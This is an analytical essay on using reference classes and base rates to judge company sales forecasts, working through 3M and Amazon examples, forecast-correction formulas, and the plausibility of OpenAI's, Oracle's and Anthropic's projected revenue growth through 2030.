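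The combined class is also a doubtful standard for 3M. It implies an 11.5% chance that 3M's sales would grow by more than 45% (almost $15 billion) in a year. Only 1.5% of firms in 3M's size class, the largest tenth, grew that fast. The combined class had the lowest quantile gap of all the one-year methods, but that score doesn't penalize a forecast for being too wide for a particular company.

The analysts' forecasts for Amazon were more optimistic. Even the lowest was above the growth of roughly three quarters of each class, and Theising and colleagues conclude that the analysts needed good reasons for their optimism. One good reason was that Amazon's sales had grown by 31% in 2018. Theising also treats Amazon's long record of outgrowing most of its class as some support for the forecasts.

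The highest forecast looks less extreme in the combined class, where 20% of members grew faster, than in the margin-change class, where 12% did. This is because the combined class contains more erratic firms, and 12.5% of its members grew by more than 45%, compared with 3.5% in the margin-change class. The combined class does not identify Amazon as a fast grower, since its median growth is 2.7% for Amazon and 6.0% for 3M, when Amazon's should be higher.

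### The chance of ten good years

The choice of class matters even more over ten years. Theising imagines an investor looking for companies that are likely to grow by more than 5% a year for a decade. Adding up the relevant rows of the published tables gives these chances:

| Reference class | 3M | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Size (sales) | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Margin change | 35.9% | 34.2% |
| Combined variables | 24.2% | 41.4% |

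An investor would slightly prefer 3M based on size or margin change, but strongly prefer Amazon based on the combined variables. The differences for size and margin change are only about two percentage points each and could easily be due to chance, while the difference for the combined variables is 17 points. The percentages in the combined classes imply about 500 cases each, so the standard error of that difference would be about 3 points if the cases were independent. Even if the effective sample size were only a quarter of that, the standard error would be about 6 points.

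Margin change hardly separates the two companies. Amazon's operating margin had risen by 4.16 points in six years and 3M's by 1.77 points, or about 0.7 and 0.3 points a year. Among firms in 2018, that put Amazon near the 70th percentile and 3M near the 60th. But Amazon's sales had tripled in five years, while 3M's had risen by about 6%. The ten-year combined class includes past sales growth over one to five years, so it can account for that difference.

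### Nominal forecasts and real growth rates

The growth rates in all these classes are adjusted for inflation, but neither study mentions adjusting the FactSet forecasts. Both studies therefore probably compared nominal forecasts with real growth rates, which makes analysts look more optimistic than they were.

With expected inflation of 2%, the range for 3M becomes −4.3% to 1.2%, or about the 24th to the 37th percentile of the combined class. By that measure, the analysts were mildly pessimistic about 3M. Amazon's range becomes 11.7% to 20.4%, which lowers it from the 77th–88th percentiles of the margin-change class to about the 72nd–86th.

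The error is small for Amazon, whose forecasts remain well above the median. It matters more for a slow-growing company, because many members of its class have growth rates within two points of the forecast. It would also matter more when inflation is high.

### What happened next

The companies' annual reports show how the forecasts turned out. Growth over five years is a compound annual rate.

| | 3M | Amazon |
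|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2018 | $32.8 billion | $232.9 billion |
| Sales in 2019 | $32.1 billion | $280.5 billion |
| Sales in 2023 | $32.7 billion | $574.8 billion |
| Growth in 2019, nominal | −1.9% | 20.5% |
| Growth in 2019, real | −3.7% | 18.3% |
| Growth per year to 2023, nominal | −0.1% | 19.8% |
| Growth per year to 2023, real | −3.8% | 15.3% |

3M's and Amazon's nominal sales growth in 2019 fell inside the analysts' ranges, near the bottom for 3M and in the upper half for Amazon. The middle of each range was about two points from actual growth. After adjusting for inflation, the median of the margin-change class was about 7 points too high for 3M and 15 points too low for Amazon. But the studies don't give the dates of the forecasts, and an analyst who forecast 2019 sales in October of that year would already have seen most of the year's results.

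Both companies' results were also well within the range of each class. Amazon's real growth in 2019 was at about the 83rd percentile of the margin-change class and the 77th of the combined class, and 3M's was at about the 25th percentile of both.

Over five years, Amazon's growth was at about the 80th percentile of the combined class, the 92nd of the margin-change class and the 99th of the size class. The pandemic helped, as sales rose 38% in 2020 when customers shopped from home. No analyst could have predicted that in 2018, with or without a reference class, although the upper part of a distribution allows for such luck.

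Amazon is now very likely to pass the test of 5% real growth a year for ten years. It would fail only if its sales in 2028 were about 20% lower than in 2023, after inflation. 3M would have to double its real sales over the same five years to pass. If Amazon passes and 3M fails, the average Brier score for the two ten-year forecasts will be 0.34 for the size class, 0.28 for margin change and 0.20 for the combined variables. A forecast of 50% for both companies would score 0.25. The combined variables would score best, but two companies are far too few to rank the methods, especially when one of them is a famous success.

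A ten-year comparison for 3M will also need an adjustment, because the company spun off its health care business as Solventum in April 2024 and its reported sales fell to about $24.6 billion.

### Correcting the forecast

An investor who distrusts a forecast can move it toward the class average. The last step of Kahneman and Tversky's procedure amounts to this formula:

corrected forecast = class mean + predictability × (inside forecast − class mean)

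Predictability is the correlation between past forecasts of this kind and their outcomes. If the correlation is 0, the past forecasts had no predictive value and the investor should use the class mean, while a correlation of 1 means the forecast needs no correction.

Suppose an analyst forecasts that Amazon's sales will grow by 18%. The mean of its margin-change class is 4.93%, so the gap is 13.07 percentage points. With a predictability of 0.3, the corrected forecast is 4.93 + 0.3 × 13.07, or 8.9%. With a predictability of 0.7, it is 14.1%.

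The lower value is close to what a simple statistical model can achieve. Chan and colleagues' regression explained 7.1% of the variation in one-year sales growth, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.27. Analysts who follow a large company and hear its managers' guidance probably do much better over one year. Nobody has published the correlation for analysts' forecasts of Amazon-sized firms, so the investor has to estimate it from past forecasts or guess.

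The corrected forecast also depends on the class, especially when predictability is low:

| Class for Amazon | Class mean | Corrected, predictability 0.3 | Corrected, predictability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (sales) | 2.75% | 7.3% | 13.4% |
| Margin change | 4.93% | 8.9% | 14.1% |
| Combined variables | 11.98% | 13.8% | 16.2% |

A few very fast growers raise the mean of the combined class, so its median is probably the better anchor. The median is only 2.73% and would give 7.3% and 13.4%, almost the same results as the size class.

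A nominal forecast should be converted to real terms before it is corrected, because the average used in the correction is real. An 18% nominal forecast is 15.7% in real terms if expected inflation is 2%. Correcting the real figure with a predictability of 0.7 gives 12.5%, or 14.7% after adding inflation back. Skipping the conversion gives 14.1%, which is too low.

The formula assumes that forecasts vary as much as outcomes do. Cautious analysts may already have moved their forecasts toward the average, and the formula would then correct them twice. The standard regression solution is to replace predictability with

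correlation × standard deviation of outcomes ÷ standard deviation of forecasts

Suppose the standard deviation is 14 points for outcomes and 7 points for forecasts, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The correction factor, which multiplies each forecast's distance from the average, is 0.5 × 14 ÷ 7 = 1, so the forecasts need no correction. Kahneman and Tversky's formula would halve that distance.

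The evidence on long-term earnings forecasts points to a factor well below 1. In Chan and colleagues' data, the companies that analysts ranked highest outgrew those they ranked lowest by only about 46% of the margin the analysts forecast, so an investor should have cut the differences between forecasts by roughly half. One-year sales forecasts are easier to make and probably need a smaller cut.

Moving forecasts toward the average removes only part of a bias that all analysts share. If every forecast is 5 points too high and predictability is 0.7, the corrected forecasts are still 3.5 points too high. The investor should subtract the average past error before applying the formula.

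The correction also produces only a single number. If growth followed a normal curve, the standard deviation around the corrected forecast would be the class's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − predictability²). For Amazon's margin-change class and a fairly reliable analyst, with a predictability of 0.7, that is 14.1 × √(1 − 0.49), or about 10 points. The middle 80% of outcomes would then run from about 1% to 27%, which is less than a third narrower than the range for the whole class.

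### Do base rates make forecasts better?

The correction assumes that people forecast better when they consider similar past cases. The test closest to company sales is *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012), which examined private equity investments and film revenues. In the private equity study, a reference class worked better than a few comparisons that the decision maker already knew. In the film study, forecasts that weighted past films by similarity were more accurate than regression models. Films have no previous year's sales to start from, so considering similar past cases may help more with them than with established companies.

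The largest experiments used forecasts of world events. From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a research team, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or up to an hour of training on base rates, averaging several estimates, updating on new evidence and avoiding common biases. Among people who worked alone, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters in each of the four years.

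Random assignment makes it likely that the training caused the improvement, but it does not show which part of the training worked. In the first year, a separate group learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases instead of learning about base rates. Its scores improved by 11%, compared with 10% for the base-rate group. Perhaps any lesson that makes people think harder about probabilities would have had a similar effect.

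In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and those who reported using comparison classes were more accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call this evidence "far from decisive" because people often misremember how they reached a judgment. They instead trained a computer model to recognize comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, without using a comparison class, while another used one by noting that the last such launch had been in 2017.

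The table shows how closely the use of comparison classes went with accuracy, measured relative to other forecasts on the same questions.

| Sample | Size | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Paid online workers, 2019 | 485 people, 27,507 forecasts | 0.18 |
| Good Judgment Project, four years | 1,948 yearly records, 69,263 forecasts | 0.32 |

The correlations correspond to about 3% and 10% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. People who wrote longer explanations also forecast better, and longer explanations contain more comparisons. But in both samples, accuracy was more strongly linked to the use of comparison classes than to length. In the fourth year, accuracy had a correlation of 0.33 with the model's scores but only 0.15 with the forecasters' own reports.

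Theising and colleagues cite this research as showing that base rates improve accuracy. Correlations can't establish that, because careful people may look up base rates and also read more news, revise their forecasts more often and choose their words more precisely. The randomized training supports a causal effect, but only for several skills taught together.

Sales forecasting also differs from these tournaments because an analyst forecasting next year's sales already has the company's accounts, guidance and decades of history. That is more distributional information than most forecasters have about a missile launch. Base rates may therefore improve a one-year forecast less than a five- or ten-year forecast, which extends beyond the company's guidance.

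Neither backtest tested corrected sales forecasts, and both studies leave that to future research. A test would need analysts' forecasts for thousands of firms over many years, with the date of each forecast. Researchers could estimate predictability from the earlier years, correct the later forecasts, and check whether the errors shrank. They could also compare the correction with a simpler one that moves every forecast toward the market-wide average, to see whether choosing similar firms makes the forecasts more accurate.

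## Forecasts faster than any past case

Some companies forecast faster growth than any case in the reference class. In the fall of 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, projected that its sales would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. In February 2026 Mauboussin and Callahan compared this with about 18,900 five-year periods since 1950 in which US public companies started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion. None of those companies had grown so fast. An investor who relied only on these past cases would put OpenAI's chance of meeting its projection at zero, which is too confident.

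### OpenAI's and Oracle's projections

OpenAI soon raised its 2029 projection to $184 billion and published projections for 2030. The table includes a similar forecast from the software company Oracle for its cloud business.

| Forecast | Starting sales | Final sales | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fall 2025 | $3.7 billion (2024) | $145 billion (2029) | 108% |
| OpenAI, early 2026 | $3.7 billion (2024) | $184 billion (2029) | 118% |
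| OpenAI, fall 2025 | $13 billion (2025) | $200 billion (2030) | 73% |
| OpenAI, early 2026 | $13.1 billion (2025) | $284 billion (2030) | 85% |
| Oracle Cloud, fall 2025 | $10 billion (fiscal 2025) | $166 billion (fiscal 2030) | 75% |

Starting from 2025 lowers the growth OpenAI needs, but also puts it among larger firms, which rarely grow as fast. Sales did not grow by 73% a year in any of the almost 3,700 periods that began with sales of $10 billion to $15 billion, or in any of the 16,400 that began with at least $6.5 billion.

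A company's projection may also differ from what it expects. Mauboussin and Callahan suspect that AI companies announced such large plans partly to discourage competitors from investing.

The Oracle forecast is for Oracle Cloud, a division that brought in 17% of the company's $57.4 billion in sales, so it is less extreme than a comparison with whole companies suggests. No company with sales of $5.6 billion or more had grown by 75% a year for five years. But if Oracle's other sales stood still, the whole company would have to grow by only about 30% a year to meet the forecast, which is still very fast for its size.

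Signed contracts also supported Oracle's forecast, but their value depends on whether the customers can pay. One customer, OpenAI, has a $300 billion data-center partnership with Oracle (Roytburg, 2026, *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*). If OpenAI falls far short of its forecast, Oracle probably will too.

### The chance of something that has never happened

Mauboussin and Callahan want investors to start from a base rate and update it with Bayes' theorem as results arrive. This fails if the starting probability is zero, because no evidence can then raise it. They therefore mention two rules for assigning a small positive probability to an event that has not occurred in N trials.

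The first rule is 3/N. If an event has a chance p in each independent trial, the chance that it never happens in N trials is (1 − p)^N, which is 5% when p is about 3/N. If p were higher, the chance of seeing the event at least once would be above 95%, so 3/N is an upper limit, not a best estimate.

The second rule is 1/(N + 2), which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial. The rule gives the average value of p after N failures, weighted by how likely each value then is. With no trials, it gives 50%, an odd starting point for growth of 108% a year. Another common starting assumption, which favors values near 0 and 1, gives about half of Laplace's figure when N is large.

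Both rules require a count of independent trials, which the 18,897 overlapping periods from 2,229 firms are not.

| What counts as a trial | N | Upper limit, 3/N | Laplace's rule, 1/(N + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five-year period | 18,897 | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| A fifth of the periods, to remove the overlap | 3,779 | 0.079% | 0.026% |
| Every firm | 2,229 | 0.135% | 0.045% |

Mauboussin and Callahan write that both rules give less than 0.1%. That is true if we count periods, but counting firms makes both figures about eight times as high, with an upper limit of 0.135%.

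The firm count is probably too cautious, because a firm that stayed in the size range for 20 years had many chances to grow at a record pace, while OpenAI's forecast covers one period. But even the firms aren't fully independent, since many went through the same booms. A chance between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000 is a reasonable starting point if OpenAI is an ordinary member of this class.

### Why 9.5 standard deviations is not a probability

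Mauboussin and Callahan also describe the $145 billion forecast as a 9.5 standard deviation outcome. Growth in the class averaged 7.0% a year with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, and (108 − 7.0) ÷ 10.6 is about 9.5. Under a normal curve, the chance of growth that far above the average is about 1 in 10^21.

AOL, which is in the reference class, grew its sales by 103% a year through its merger with Time Warner, 9.1 standard deviations above the average. Under a normal curve, the chance of that is about 1 in 15 quintillion, yet it happened within 19,000 periods. Mauboussin and Callahan acknowledge that growth rates have far fatter tails than a normal curve, and in May they added that the statistics "do not apply literally".

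The chance is very different under a more realistic curve, the tent shape that Amaral and colleagues found for logarithmic growth rates. On the logarithmic scale, the forecast growth of 108% a year is 0.73, the average is about 0.07 and the standard deviation is roughly 0.10. The forecast is therefore 6.6 standard deviations above the average, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 25,000 under the tent-shaped curve. If the standard deviation were 0.12, the chance would be about 1 in 5,000.

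These figures are rough, because nobody can check a curve's shape beyond the most extreme case observed. But they are close to the range obtained by counting trials, while the normal curve's estimate is off by a factor of more than a million billion.

### Would a software-only class look better?

Some readers of the February report asked whether a reference class of technology companies would make the forecast look more plausible. Mauboussin and Callahan replied in May that the question seems to come from the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and rate "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller".

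The full sample already includes every software company, so narrowing it to software can't add a faster-growing one. If no company in the full sample grew by 108% a year, no software company did.

Under the conjunction rule, the chance that a firm makes software *and* grows fast can't exceed the chance that a firm grows fast. But an investor who already knows that the firm makes software needs the chance of fast growth *given* that fact, which can be higher or lower than the chance for all firms.

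Suppose that 100 of 1,000 firms make software. Ten of the 1,000 grow fast, and five of those ten make software. A firm picked at random has a 1% chance of growing fast and a 0.5% chance of being a fast-growing software firm. A software firm picked at random has a 5% chance of growing fast.

Mauboussin and Callahan's figures support the same conclusion. They cover nominal five-year sales growth for companies with starting sales of $2 billion to $5 billion. The last column is a rough estimate, made by applying a tent-shaped curve directly to each class's average and standard deviation.

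| Class | Periods | Average growth | Standard deviation (points) | Estimated chance of growth above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 19,264 | 6.9% | 11.1 | 0.7% |
| Information technology | 1,610 | 6.1% | 13.3 | 1.4% |
| Software and services | 580 | 5.1% | 14.7 | 1.7% |
| Software | 350 | 5.4% | 14.7 | 1.8% |

Software companies of this size grew slightly more slowly on average than all firms, but their growth varied more, so very fast growth was probably more than twice as likely among them. By Mauboussin and Callahan's normal approximation, the $145 billion forecast is 9.1 standard deviations above the mean for all firms and 7.0 above the mean for software firms. Taken at face value, these figures make reaching the forecast almost 30 million times as likely for a software firm.

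The main drawback of the software class is its small size. With 350 periods the 3/N limit is 0.9%, but if each firm contributed as many periods as in the full sample, the class would contain only about 41 firms, and the limit for 41 firms is 7%. The class doesn't support OpenAI's forecast, but it provides little evidence against it. Industry groups also scored worse than the market-wide class in the five-year backtests, so their probabilities need correcting in any case.

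AI companies may also be poor matches for software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists its SIC code as 7372, packaged software, on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Selling another copy of traditional software costs almost nothing, but an AI company needs computing power for every answer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure and had sales of $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

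### Whether the past still applies

The full class could also mislead if companies can now grow faster than before. Mauboussin and Callahan offer three reasons to think so.

The first is how quickly people adopted the technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok, 28 months for Instagram, and seven years for the internet as a whole. But many users pay nothing. OpenAI had about 20 million paid subscriptions in April 2025.

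The second reason is that OpenAI was already growing quickly. Its sales rose by about 255% in 2025, to $13.1 billion. Other companies have grown that fast in a year, but mostly because they acquired another company or recovered from a slump.

The third is the growing importance of intangible assets, which are associated with faster and more variable sales growth. It is hard to know how much to adjust the base rates for this. Average real growth in OpenAI's size class was only 2.4% a year in the 2010s, less than in the 1990s, so any benefit from intangible assets did not show up in the average. A wider spread of growth rates would matter more than a higher average for a forecast this extreme.

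Earlier general purpose technologies, meaning those that spread through the whole economy and keep improving, are only weak evidence against a forecast of 108% annual growth. Mauboussin and Callahan mention two since 1950, the integrated circuit (1958) and the commercial internet (1991), and no company in their sample grew that fast from either. But if the relevant trials are technologies and not companies, there are only two trials, and Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance that the next such technology will lead to that growth.

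AI companies also depend on physical construction, which often runs late. In the geographer Bent Flyvbjerg's database of 16,000 large projects, 47.9% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. Data centers may do better than most projects because builders can repeat modular designs.

Mergers count against the forecast as well, because AOL, the nearest precedent, owed its 103% to one.

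The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, searched more widely in October 2025 and excluded growth that came mainly from mergers. It found seven US companies in 50 years that had gone from about $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years. ByteDance, the private Chinese owner of TikTok, took five years, growing about 58% a year. OpenAI was planning at the time to do it in three years.

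Epoch AI searched for precedents mostly by asking three AI models and then doing spot checks, so it may have missed some companies. The best precedent it found was the chip maker Nvidia, whose sales more than doubled in each of two consecutive years from a base of about $28 billion. Two other companies, the drug maker Gilead and the gas exporter Cheniere, doubled their sales in a single year from a base of more than $10 billion, but sales at both then leveled off and fell.

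Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI would earn about $220 billion a year if AI made all work that people can do remotely 10% more productive and OpenAI captured a tenth of the gain. The market could therefore be large enough for the forecast of $145 billion, but both 10% figures are guesses.

### Run rates and yearly sales

The historical tables use sales over a full year, but news reports about AI companies usually give an annualized run rate. A run rate scales sales from a recent quarter, month or even day up to 12 months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

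A fast-growing company's sales for a year are well below its run rate at the end of that year. If sales triple over a year at a steady growth rate, the year's total is only about 61% of the final run rate. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its sales for that year were nearly $4.6 billion. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina 2026) takes the sales figure from Reuters, whose reporter reviewed a draft of the company's filing. By the end of July 2026 Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion, which is 14 times its 2025 sales but only seven times its run rate seven months earlier.

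Run rates also depend on how a company calculates them. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI adds subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

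The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's sales rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in that quarter. That is an average annual rate of $40 billion over the quarter, or about $49 billion by its end if growth was steady. These sales are consistent with the lower figure but not with the $70 billion that OpenAI gave earlier.

The companies also count sales differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud providers, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Counting the full price makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, but it distorts Anthropic's growth rate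 only if the cloud providers' share of its sales changes.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's growth in 2026

The last two rows of the table are estimates. For Anthropic, they assume that fourth-quarter sales equal third-quarter sales. For OpenAI, they assume fourth-quarter sales of $12.5 billion, in line with its run rate, and first-quarter sales of $5 billion to $6.7 billion.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
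|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Estimated sales in 2026 | $50 billion | $35 billion |
| Multiple of 2025 sales | 11 | 2.7 |

Anthropic's 2025 sales put it in the $2 billion to $5 billion class that Mauboussin and Callahan used for OpenAI. If its sales stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year until 2030, its five-year growth would be 71% a year. Only about one in 1,000 cases in that class grew by even 55% to 60% a year. To match the 108% a year that had no precedent, Anthropic would need sales of about $180 billion in 2030, which requires growth of 38% a year from 2026.

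Sales could also fall. In the first half of 2026, 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage-based sales, and many customers have no long-term commitment. Sales growth also slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue.

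Anthropic's growth is evidence that the old reference class understates how fast a leading AI company can grow, but Anthropic attracts attention because it succeeded. You and Bye count only Anthropic and OpenAI as specialized AI developers with run rates above $1 billion. An investor who had picked an AI company at random in 2023 would probably have picked a different one.

You and Bye combine the sales of the two leading companies so that sales moving from one to the other don't count as growth. The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. They offer two explanations for the acceleration. Programming tools may have passed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, as ChatGPT did in 2022, in which case growth should soon slow. Or each improvement in AI may open new markets, which would let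 growth continue for longer. It can't continue indefinitely, because if the industry tripled every year, it would be as large as today's world economy in about six years.

A simple trend predicted OpenAI's sales well for a time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) estimated that the company's run rate was growing 3.2-fold a year and would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. It reached about $21 billion. The same trend implied about $42 billion for August 2026, when the actual figure was just over $40 billion. For the end of November it implied about $61 billion, but the run rate was $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. Forlini reports that the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model was at least partly to blame.

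Despite the flat autumn, OpenAI is ahead of the pace it needed to reach its original goal. Growth of 108% a year would have brought sales to $16 billion in 2026, less than half of the estimated $35 billion. It now needs to grow about 61% a year for three years to reach $145 billion in 2029, or 74% a year to reach $184 billion. The lower target requires sales to multiply by 4.1 in three years. Nvidia's sales grew by about that much in two years, from a base of $28 billion, so the goal now has a precedent, which it lacked in 2024.

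Bayes' theorem shows how far two such years can move a small starting probability. Suppose that sales rise ninefold in the first two years at half of the companies that reach a goal like OpenAI's, and at one in 2,000 of those that don't. These two figures are invented, but they make the growth 1,000 times as likely if the company is going to succeed. The starting probability then has a large effect on the result:

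| Starting probability | Source | After the first two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,231 | Laplace's rule, counting firms | 31% |
| 1 in 18,899 | Laplace's rule, counting periods | 5% |
| 1 in 10^21 | Normal curve | Practically zero |

An investor who had taken the 9.5 standard deviations literally would still have considered the goal impossible after sales had risen ninefold. The choice between counting firms and counting periods also matters more than it seemed to at the start, when both probabilities were well below 0.1%.

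Sales have been flat since September, which should lower these probabilities again, though by how much depends on whether the pause lasts. If OpenAI's sales stay at $50 billion throughout 2027, they will need to grow 70% in each of the following two years to reach $145 billion.
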